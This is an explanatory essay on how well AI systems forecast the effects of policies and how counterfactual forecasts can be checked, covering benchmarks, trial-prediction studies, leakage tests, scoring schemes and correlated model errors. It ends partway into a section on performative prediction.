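Another criticism of ForecastBench is that it gives participants a recent market price for each market question, so a forecaster could do well by copying that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

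Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well copying would do. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Copying the price would earn 70.9 on the market questions. The superforecasters have 75.6 and Cassi's system has 76.6, but most entries are below the copying score. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. (This is a slightly harsh standard, because it uses prices ten days newer than the ones participants saw.)

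Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Both were already at the center of the dispute, so their results are better evidence of skill than if Dominus had picked them out of 527 entries for their good scores. Scores picked that way could easily be due to luck.

The institute also runs some of its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. The gap shows how much of a respectable score can come from the market price, which most policy questions don't have. Cassi's system might not do as badly without the price, because the institute's models lack the search tools that competitors use.

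For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles. About a third concerned regulation or US government policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. About 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.206. The model therefore had real skill, and few of these questions are likely to have had a market price it could copy.

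AI has also gained on human forecasters in other contests. Metaculus's professional forecasters led the bots in four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By November 2026, Alexander reported, AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans in both the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench.

AI itself is an exception, because good forecasters of both kinds keep underestimating its progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. AI has since solved one. This is a reason to doubt forecasts about a pause on AI training, because they depend on how capable the systems would become without the pause.

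### From plain to conditional questions

An AI forecaster may be good at predicting whether an agency will issue a rule by December but not at predicting what the rule would do. When the institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the models seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant.

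Alexander gives no scores, and AI forecasters have improved a lot since then. The institute's experts expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually, not suddenly once a model grasps the idea. They wouldn't guess whether current systems were better or worse at it than an average smart person, but they thought top superforecasters were still ahead. They are working on a new benchmark and expect a better measure within months.

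Until then, the best evidence comes from randomized trials, which test causal forecasts directly.

### Predicting trials from their plans

Economists often register a plan for a trial before they have the results, describing the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to six AI models and asked them to predict the effects. The trials' results first became public in 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models she tested on them.

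Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into questions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the questions, both without access to the results. One question was how many percentage points a group of pricing schemes would add to the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The models answered from the plan and what they had learned in training, without web search. For each effect, they gave an average forecast and an 80% range.

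The plans produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the finished papers. Others failed checks on whether the question and the result measured the same thing, or had results that Vivalt could not convert to standard deviations. That left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra has the most recent training data, so Vivalt tested it only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

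Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. In a school system where marks have an SD of 25, that is about 1.3 marks. Its average error was larger, at 0.098 SD, because a few forecasts were far off.

Vivalt also reports the mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. A forecast of 0.3 SD for an effect of 0.1 SD has a squared error of 0.04, four times as much as a forecast of 0.2 SD. These are the scores for papers since May:

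| Forecast | Mean squared error | Adjusted for noise in the results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last two rows show simple methods that any useful forecaster should beat. Always guessing zero is harder to beat than it sounds, because most of the treatments had small effects. Astra's error was about 47% lower than that of always guessing zero and 39% lower than that of using the average effect in other papers.

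The last column adjusts for the fact that a trial only estimates the true effect. If a trial's result has a standard error of 0.1 SD, even a forecast equal to the true effect would have an average squared error of 0.01. Vivalt subtracts this unavoidable error where the papers provide enough information. After this adjustment, Astra's error was less than half that of either simple method.

A more demanding comparison is with someone who has read the earlier studies of the same kind of program. Vivalt took an older collection of trials and predicted each paper's result from the others on the same program and outcome, with a median error of 0.093 SD. The older trials had larger effects, so Vivalt rescaled them to match. The mean squared error was then 0.035, still worse than Astra's 0.021, but with so few papers the difference could be chance.

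Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same trials, so the study can't show whether Astra would have beaten a panel of economists. But Astra's forecasts were less exaggerated than the human forecasts in DellaVigna and Vivalt's study, which needed cutting by about half. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the actual effect tended to be about 0.086 SD higher, so a policymaker who halved its forecasts would probably overcorrect.

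### Ranges and outliers

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, as its ranges contained only 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so a ministry could use the ranges to decide which programs most need a trial.

Choosing programs by the top of the forecast range can give different answers from choosing them by the average forecast. When Vivalt selected the top tenth of effects by their 90th percentile instead of their average, 21% to 40% of the selections changed, depending on the model. A government looking for pilot projects might prefer to use the 90th percentile, since it can drop the failures and expand the rare big success. It should be careful, though, because a noisy trial also produces a wide range.

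A few papers account for much of the total error. Astra's mean squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper was left out, so the overall result doesn't depend on any single study. But a policymaker deciding on one program can't average over 21 papers, and the forecast for that program may be one of the outliers.

### Had the models seen the answers?

A model isn't forecasting a trial's results if they were in its training data, a problem called leakage. Testing the model only on papers released after its training cutoff isn't enough to prevent this, because researchers often describe their findings in seminars or interviews long before the paper appears.

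Vivalt searched for early disclosures in conference abstracts, academics' websites and the press, and dropped any paper with a disclosed result. Vivalt also asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study but recognized results from some of the excluded papers, which suggests that asking can catch at least some leaks. Vivalt then removed up to about half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best, and the models still beat the average effect in the remaining papers.

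The plans sometimes contained strong hints. Two studies, one about newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and the other about discrimination by nursing homes, supplied 594 of Astra's 862 questions, and both plans included pilot findings. The nursing-home plan reported racial gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points in how the homes had responded.

This affects the headline result less than it might seem, because the mean squared error gives each paper equal weight and the two studies count for only 2 of the 21. When Vivalt removed every paper with pilot findings, Astra's error rose to 0.023 and the error from using other papers' average effect rose to 0.038, so Astra's advantage stayed about the same size. Using pilot data is also legitimate, because policymakers would often have some too.

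The selection of studies is harder to correct for. Vivalt needed studies with detailed plans and clearly reported results, which may be easier to predict than others. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans, perhaps because models do better with more information, or perhaps just because researchers write more about straightforward trials.

### Simulated survey respondents

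In other experiments, a model simulates the participants' responses instead of predicting the effect directly. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 for 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary Americans, showed it the messages the real participants had seen, and asked how each person would respond. The predicted effect was the difference between its answers with and without a message.

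GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results across 469 effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was better at ranking treatments than at judging how well they worked. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary that its predicted effects were about twice the real ones. DellaVigna and Vivalt found about the same exaggeration in people's forecasts. Newer models forecasting directly from a plan exaggerated much less. It is unclear whether the improvement comes from the models or the method, because the two studies differ in both. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

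Older work suggests that GPT-4 was weaker at predicting who benefits most. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 playing the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a job program might help young people but not older ones. Interactions matter for policy because a program's effect can also depend on where and when it is run.

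### Rule changes on a social network

Most of these experiments test messages and modest programs. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines changes to the rules of an entire platform, which are closer to policy decisions. The Chinese social network Weibo lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. The paper covers five changes to this system between November 2023 and October 2025, including one that paid users 5 to 50 yuan for some approved corrections.

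Four AI models and 12 people who knew the system predicted whether each rule change would be followed by an increase, a decrease or little change in four measures, including the number of corrections and the number of people writing them. There were 40 questions, each covering either the first two weeks or days 29 to 90. The forecasters saw the text of the new rules and up to 90 days of earlier data.

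GPT-6 Astra got 67% right and the people averaged 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 got 53%, DeepSeek-V4.1 got 52%, and Qwen3.6 got 39%, slightly below the 40% that answering "increase" every time would have got.

Astra's lead is encouraging, but it could be luck, because the 40 questions are about only five events and answers about the same event are often related. For example, if payments attract more writers, they will probably also lead to more corrections, so a model that correctly predicts the effect of one rule change can get several answers right.

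The right answers are also uncertain. Nobody could observe Weibo without the new rules, so the researchers used a few weeks of earlier data to estimate what would have happened without them. They counted anything within 20% of that estimate as little change. If a news event boosted activity just after a rule change, they would count the boost as part of the outcome. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the outcomes as associated with the policies and don't claim that the policies caused them.

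Predicting the direction of a change was also much easier than predicting its course over time. In a separate task, the models helped set up a simulation of daily activity after each change. Even with 10 to 30 days of data from after the change, the simulations barely correlated with the later ups and downs. An official could not use them to decide how many moderators to have on duty in a particular week.

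### Forecasting the past

Leakage is a bigger risk in the Weibo test than in Vivalt's, because the last outcomes date from January 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to the end of April. Astra is unlikely to have memorized daily counts from an archive that the researchers built, but its training data could still include text saying that the payments were popular.

Researchers often try to solve this problem by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models can follow that instruction by asking them for one-year forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and economic growth.

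The test compares two versions of the same request. The first gives the date as November 15, 2008, lists the latest figures (an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%), and instructs the model not to use any knowledge from after November 2005. The second changes only the date, to February 15, 2030. A model that follows this instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be about the same.

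Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each version. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed. The models predicted lower growth, inflation and interest rates with the 2008 date than with the 2030 date, as if the figures marked the start of a recession.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to tell whether it is using knowledge of later events. DeepSeek often didn't mention the financial crisis and gave sensible-sounding arguments based on the figures alone, yet it drew different conclusions from the same figures when the date changed. Qwen3 was more obvious in one case, when it was forecasting from August 2008 and referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

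Models might also respond to the date itself, without using knowledge they were told to ignore. To test this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different dates after the models' release, when the models could not have known the outcomes. The forecasts varied, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season, but the differences were usually much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Leakage is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the failure. The three models date from 2025 and answered without extended reasoning, so newer ones might follow the instruction better.

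Even a model that made no use of what happened later would have an unfair advantage on past questions. Its training data includes years of articles, official reports and memoirs about 2008, but much less about the months just before its release. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. A government that tested a model on the 2008 crisis might then rely on it in a new crisis that its training data covers far less thoroughly.

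The safest test of a model's forecasts uses only results that appeared after its training. This works well for trials, because researchers can collect data for years and keep the results private until they publish. It works less well for national policies, whose effects become public gradually through statistics and news reports. A model released three years into a five-year policy has already been trained on reports about the first three years, and its maker will probably have replaced it by the time the last results arrive.

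### Why a national policy is harder

Of the 39 studies that Vivalt started with, 37 were randomized. The other two, on school phone bans and on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food stamps, are the closest to ordinary policymaking. Both compare how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy. Vivalt plots the forecast error for each paper, but two studies are too few to judge how accurate AI forecasts are for policies like these.

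Scores for such studies are also harder to interpret. If schools ban phones when discipline is getting worse, a comparison with other schools could make the bans look harmful. A forecaster who correctly predicted the bans' effect would then score worse than one who expected the bias and predicted the study's result. Randomization prevents this bias in trials, but governments don't adopt national policies at random.

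Trial results can also be a poor guide to a national policy when the program affects people outside it. Suppose 1,000 people are competing for 500 jobs, and a trial gives 100 of them coaching. Sixty of the 100 find work, which leaves 440 jobs for the other 900 people, or about 49%. Coaching therefore appears to raise employment by 11 percentage points. But if the government coaches all 1,000 and the number of jobs stays the same, 500 people still find work. An AI forecaster that predicted 11 points would get a perfect score on the trial, but a minister who used that forecast for the national program would wrongly expect 110 more people to be in work.

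## How can a forecast about a path not taken be checked?

Suppose Chicago asks two forecasters, Ruth and Sam, about a congestion charge. Ruth predicts that traffic will fall by 15% with the charge and stay the same without it. Sam predicts a 15% fall with the charge and a 13% fall without it, because a new train line is about to open. The city introduces the charge, and traffic falls by 15%. Both get perfect scores, although Ruth thinks the charge cut traffic by 15 percentage points and Sam thinks it cut traffic by only 2. No later event can show who was right about the charge's effect, because nobody can observe what traffic would have been without it.

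Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that was not chosen. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, lists policy advice among the kinds of information that nobody can verify, so policymakers have to trust the experts.

Coherence checks can't help in choosing between Ruth's and Sam's forecasts, because both are coherent. That choice requires a substitute for the unobserved outcome of the path not taken.

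### Other people and other places

Researchers most often estimate the outcome of a path not taken from other people who did take it, as in a randomized trial. A trial can check a forecast of the average effect, but not of the effect on each person. If tutoring raised marks by 5 points on average, every pupil may have gained 5, or half may have gained 20 while the other half lost 10.

Governments can't afford a trial for every forecast, but testing a random sample is enough. Lehmann points out that a good scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. Suppose a ministry collects forecasts for 40 proposed programs and can pay for four trials. If it draws the four by lot after the forecasts are in, each forecast has a 10% chance of being checked. That cuts the expected payment for every answer to a tenth, so the honest answer still has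 the highest expected payment. The average error on the four programs is also a fair, if rough, estimate of the average error on all 40. If the ministry tested only its favorites, forecasters could guess which answers mattered and neglect the rest. The method works only if the lottery can pick any of the programs, so it can't be used for a national pause on AI training.

A government that wants everyone to get a policy eventually can still introduce it at different times in different places. Say ten towns start a burglary-prevention scheme in January and ten more start a year later. Over that year, monthly burglaries per town fall from 100 to 80 in the early group and from 90 to 85 in the late group. The late group's fall of 5 is an estimate of how much burglaries would have fallen in the early towns without the scheme, so the scheme's estimated effect is 15 fewer burglaries per town each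 month.

That estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the early towns volunteered after an unusually bad year, their burglaries would probably have fallen by more than 5 without any scheme. Drawing the order by lot solves this problem, but the comparison still ends when the late towns join. Effects that take years to build up, like the employment effects in Vivalt's guaranteed income study, would need a longer gap before the late towns join.

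Researchers can also check a model's forecasts against published studies of real policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 40 policy evaluations from economics and social science, using five ways of asking and collecting 8,000 answers. The models were right 79.6% of the time on average, but they had serious failures on policies whose effects were the opposite of what most people would expect. Officials most need forecasts for those policies, since they can guess the obvious effects themselves. The models may have read some of these studies in training, which would inflate their accuracy and make their failures stronger evidence of poor forecasting.

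### Estimating the missing branch

If a policy takes effect everywhere at once, the only available comparison may be with the period before it. Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity before each of the five rule changes on Weibo. The model included a straight-line trend, a weekly pattern, and deviations that partly carry over from one day to the next. They then ran it forward to estimate what activity would have been without the change.

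The "truth" then depends on the model. Suppose users were submitting 100 corrections a day when the rules changed, and the number had been rising by one a day. Sixty days later, they submit 125 a day. If the rise would have continued without the new rules, there would have been 160, so the rules cut submissions by 22%. If it would have stopped at 100, the rules increased submissions by 25%. Under Fan and colleagues' 20% threshold, the correct answer would be "decrease" in the first case and "increase" in the second. A forecaster could score well just by guessing which trend the graders would use.

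The graders also need to know when the policy began. One of the five Weibo events was an update to the published rules, and Fan and colleagues could not verify when its contents took effect. Eight of their 40 questions are about that event.

Economists often improve the estimate by finding a weighted mix of other cities whose traffic closely followed Chicago's for years, and using it to represent Chicago without the charge. This method, called synthetic control, accounts for a national recession, which a trend line would miss. It would not settle the argument between Ruth and Sam, because only Chicago got the new train line, so the estimated effect of the charge would include the effect of the trains.

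Graders can test their method on dates when no policy changed. If it finds "effects" of 10% on those dates, it can't reliably distinguish a forecaster who predicted 5% from one who predicted 12%. Graders should also publish the method before the policy starts, so that nobody can pick a trend to suit a favorite forecaster. Even with these checks, the approach works best for large, sudden effects on things counted daily. It is poorly suited to major AI accidents, which are too rare to have a trend.

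### Replaying a game

Researchers can run a simulation both with and without a given decision, then check forecasts about either outcome. ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the game Freeciv to test AI forecasters this way, much as IARPA's FOCUS program tested people.

The forecaster reads a report on a game that has reached turn 60. The report's roughly 300 lines of tables and few maps show each civilization's money, cities and technologies and what has happened so far. In one game, the Komi civilization has 19 cities, and two of its four rivals have lost all their territory. A typical question is whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then plays on, and the researchers score the forecast.

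The main set has 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 games, all ordinary forecasts with no intervention. Lee and colleagues report detailed results for nine models, whose average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The nine models averaged 0.205 on questions about 30 turns ahead but 0.264 at about 210 turns, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. They answered questions about facts in the reports almost perfectly, so they had read the reports correctly.

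For causal forecasts, the researchers made one change to a copy of the saved game before playing on. They either switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, which is more than any civilization had in the Komi's game at turn 60. Each model made two forecasts of the same outcomes, one with information about the change and one without it. The "gain" is how much the information reduced the model's error, with both forecasts scored on the changed game.

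All nine models gained from both changes, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So, on average, they adjusted their forecasts in a useful direction.

Another result seems to contradict this. Lee and colleagues gave the republic questions to Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained an "if" that changed nothing. When the "if" was the switch to a republic, its error more than doubled, to 0.360, which is strange because the switch was both true and relevant.

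The likely explanation is that the 0.169 and the 0.360 come from different games. Take a single question, with invented numbers. The model gives the Komi a 36% chance of passing 25 cities, and raises this to 40% when it learns that they will become a republic. In the original game they don't pass 25, and in the changed game they do:

| Forecast | Error in the original game | Error in the changed game |
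|---|---|---|
| 36%, not told of the republic | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 40%, told of the republic | not applicable | 0.36 |

Telling the model about the republic reduced its error in the changed game from 0.41 to 0.36. But comparing the ordinary forecast in the original game with the informed forecast in the changed game shows the error rising from 0.13 to 0.36. The change of government disrupted the trends in the report, and the model adjusted its forecast in the right direction but not by enough.

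Lee and colleagues don't specify which game the 0.169 comes from. If they scored it on the changed game too, then learning about the republic made Opus 4.5's forecasts much worse, and the gains of nine other models would not rule that out. Either way, 0.360 is far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so even if the information helped Opus 4.5, it still forecast the results of the intervention badly.

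Chance also complicates the comparison, because two copies of a game can diverge after a lucky battle unrelated to the republic. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each branch many times, which is impossible with real events, and scoring forecasts against how often the outcome occurs. If the Komi pass 25 cities in 70 of 100 replays, the right forecast is about 70%.

They call their two interventions demonstrations, not a full test. They also warn that Freeciv is a simplified world and that the layout of the reports may affect the forecasts. They add that the game's computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. Their comparison with people is only a pilot, in which ten participants did no better than someone who spread their bets evenly.

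*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later Freeciv test, has stronger controls. It continued each saved game in four ways: twice unchanged, once with a real change, and once with a placebo change that should have almost no effect. It then compared how much each change altered the model's forecast with how much it altered the game's outcome. A perfect match scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 4 cities and the model predicts that it will add 10, the score is 1 − 6/4, or −0.5.

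Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But nine scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better by predicting that nothing would happen. They moved their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. This makes the earlier placebo result for Opus 4.5 less reassuring, because an average error can stay the same while the individual forecasts move up and down. The models have room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13 when it had tools and a manual on how the game works. Li and colleagues estimate that, because of chance, even complete knowledge of the game would reach only +0.39.

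Users could apply the placebo test to forecasts about real policies. A city could ask an AI forecaster how traffic would change if the transport department changed its logo. The true effect is almost certainly zero, so the city can check the answer without observing the path not taken. If the forecast still moves by 3 points, a forecast 5-point effect for a real policy deserves little trust.

It is less clear whether the other results carry over to real policies. Alexander concedes that the world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts should be different there. One reason might be that drivers and AI laboratories react to policies they see coming, as in the Lucas critique, while Freeciv's computer players don't. Models that do well on Li and colleagues' test also tend to do well at real-world forecasting, but the real-world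 rankings can't show whether causal skill transfers.

Simulated societies in which language models play individual people look more like real societies. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) notes that research on them has mostly tested whether the behavior is plausible, not which causal claims a simulated intervention can justify. Replaying such a society with and without a policy gives the policy's exact effect on the simulated people, but it doesn't show whether real people would react the same way, which is what the forecast is about.

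### Agreement with other forecasters

For questions with no trial, useful history or realistic simulation, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests paying forecasters for agreeing with other good forecasters. The organizer splits people with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and well-informed, her best guess at its answer is her best guess at the truth. The method also works for questions that will resolve too late for anyone to collect a reward, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

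People can also agree without doing any work. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Once everyone says zero, nobody gains by changing alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too, but this holds only if careful people reach the same answer.

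Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other team won't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each has only a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and a specialist who has read the article would do better to ignore it.

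Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things that would soon be known, including oil prices, Covid-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. Some competed for a bonus based on what happened, others for a bonus based on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest had no reason to be accurate. Those who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and more accurate than the people with no incentive. (They did slightly worse on a second measure, which counted their whole range of estimates.)

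Lehmann objects that this wasn't quite the proposed method, because the participants were predicting the forecasts of people they knew to be better forecasters. That gave them more reason to aim at the truth than they would have had if predicting their equals. After reviewing more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using any of them yet. In one experiment with a related scheme, online workers soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and they told the truth less often than people paid a flat fee.

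In August 2020 Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on a real policy problem. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies if the government adopted it immediately and nothing else changed. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000.

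Later studies that compared places with different policies support parts of the ranking. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had also ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom. But they had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the order was stricter than most real ones. If so, the later studies can't show whether the forecasters ranked it correctly.

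The forecast of deaths without any new policy did resolve. The pooled estimate for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecasters were off by more than twice the effect they predicted for their best package. If the other team's median was near the pooled figure, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

### A later forecaster as the judge

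Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the other team with a forecaster who knows more. People make forecasts one after another, and each can see all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome, and everyone else earns money for having moved the market toward it. With r for the last forecast, q for the person's own and p for the one just before, the payment is

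r · log(q/p) + (1 − r) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose Sam moves the market from 50% to 70%. Sam earns about 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses about 0.17 if it is 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so the market doesn't reward the lazy agreement in the pandemic example.

Sam might still try to mislead whoever comes last by making an extreme forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last few forecasters a flat fee, which puts several people between the last forecast and anyone whose payment depends on it. Each of those people adds new information, which dilutes Sam's influence. The paper proves that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. It doesn't include a test of the design on people, and the proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that, given the truth,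 each person's information is independent of everyone else's.

Later forecasters know more about many long-range questions because news keeps arriving. Once Chicago adopts the charge, though, nobody can observe what would have happened there without it. Forecasters can still learn from other cities' charges, but if later forecasters all share a wrong idea about Chicago, the market will pay people to move their forecasts toward it.

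Both methods fail when forecasters share an error, because they cannot distinguish agreement on a mistake from agreement on the truth. The economists who forecast the lost-wallet experiment would have agreed with one another and earned their bonuses even though they missed its main finding.

The danger is greater with language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. These are also older models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so newer models may not fix the problem.

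If forecasters' errors are unbiased, equally large on average, and have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging n forecasts reduces the expected squared error to ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasts removes 53% of the squared error, and averaging a large number removes almost 80%. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three removes 15%, and no number of forecasts can remove more than 23%.

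Combined forecasts run into the same limit in practice. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined US Covid-19 forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, only slightly better than the best single model's 33%. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, the improvement would have been about 97%. A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

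Two teams that rely on the same chatbot would agree closely whether or not it was right. An organizer who wants to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy should therefore choose forecasters who think differently and give them different evidence.

### Scoring the steps

A forecast of an effect usually rests on smaller claims, many of which can be checked against what happens. Suppose a forecaster expects a law on AI incidents to reduce accidents by 5%. The forecaster reasons that companies will report 80% of incidents instead of 30%, that regulators will act on half of the extra reports, and that accidents will fall by 1% for every additional 5% of incidents acted on. The arithmetic is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.05, or 5%.

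If the law passes, anyone can count the reports and the regulators' actions. Suppose companies report 80% of incidents, but regulators act on only a tenth of the extra reports. The same calculation then gives an effect of 1%, so the forecast was probably far too high, even if accidents fell by 5% that year for some other reason. The 30% describes what would happen without the law, but it can be tested against records from before the law or from other countries, so only the 0.20 has no direct check.

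Some steps in a forecast can be checked whichever policy a government chooses. Sam's forecast for Chicago depended on the new train line, and the city can count the line's passengers with or without a congestion charge. If the line opens two years late, Sam's 13% is hard to defend. The train line provides the only direct evidence in the example for choosing between Sam's forecast and Ruth's.

Li and colleagues scored models' intermediate predictions as well as their final answers in Freeciv, a game in which the computer records every step, and found mistakes that scoring the final answers alone would have missed. Policymakers won't have such complete records, so the forecaster has to write down the steps, with dates and criteria for resolution, before the decision. Forecasters who choose their own steps may pick easy ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential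 Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring to judge which questions are most informative, though that would reintroduce shared errors.

A forecast's conclusion can be wrong even if every step in it is right, because the forecaster may have left out a step, such as companies moving abroad to avoid the law. Finding a wrong step is more useful because it shows which part of the forecast to revise, although two wrong steps can cancel out and leave the conclusion correct.

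The best check depends on the kind of claim:

| Check | Claims it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials, or a lottery for which forecasts to test | Average effects of programs that people or places can receive separately | Can't test a single national decision |
| Policies introduced at different times | Effects that appear before the last places join | Early places may differ from late ones |
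| Statistical estimate of the missing branch | Large, sudden effects on something measured often | The "truth" depends on the model |
| Simulated worlds | Whether a forecaster can predict the effects of interventions at all | Skill in a game may not transfer |
| Reciprocal scoring | Rankings of policies that nobody can test in time | Rewards shared errors |
| Self-resolving markets | Long-range questions on which information keeps arriving | Needs independent information, and the missing branch produces no news |
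| Scoring the steps | Forecasts that spell out how a policy would work | At least one step usually stays untested |

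## Does a forecaster have reason to be truthful when its forecast shapes the decision?

Scoring a forecast also gives the forecaster a goal. Human forecasters compete for fees and rankings, and companies train AI forecasters to score well on resolved questions. So whether a decision-maker can trust the forecasts depends partly on which forecasts score best.

Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way, as the Brier score does, are called *proper*: forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is

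(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals p. The second part is luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance.

Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first part, by being honest. This requires that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event, an assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. When a government uses the forecasts to choose a policy, the forecaster can influence which event gets scored, and so can also reduce the part due to luck.

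### Steering toward the predictable option

Suppose a city is choosing between two job programs. If adopted, program A would have a 60% chance of success and program B a 10% chance. The city asks a forecaster for each program's chance of success, adopts the program with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster 1 minus the squared error of that program's forecast.

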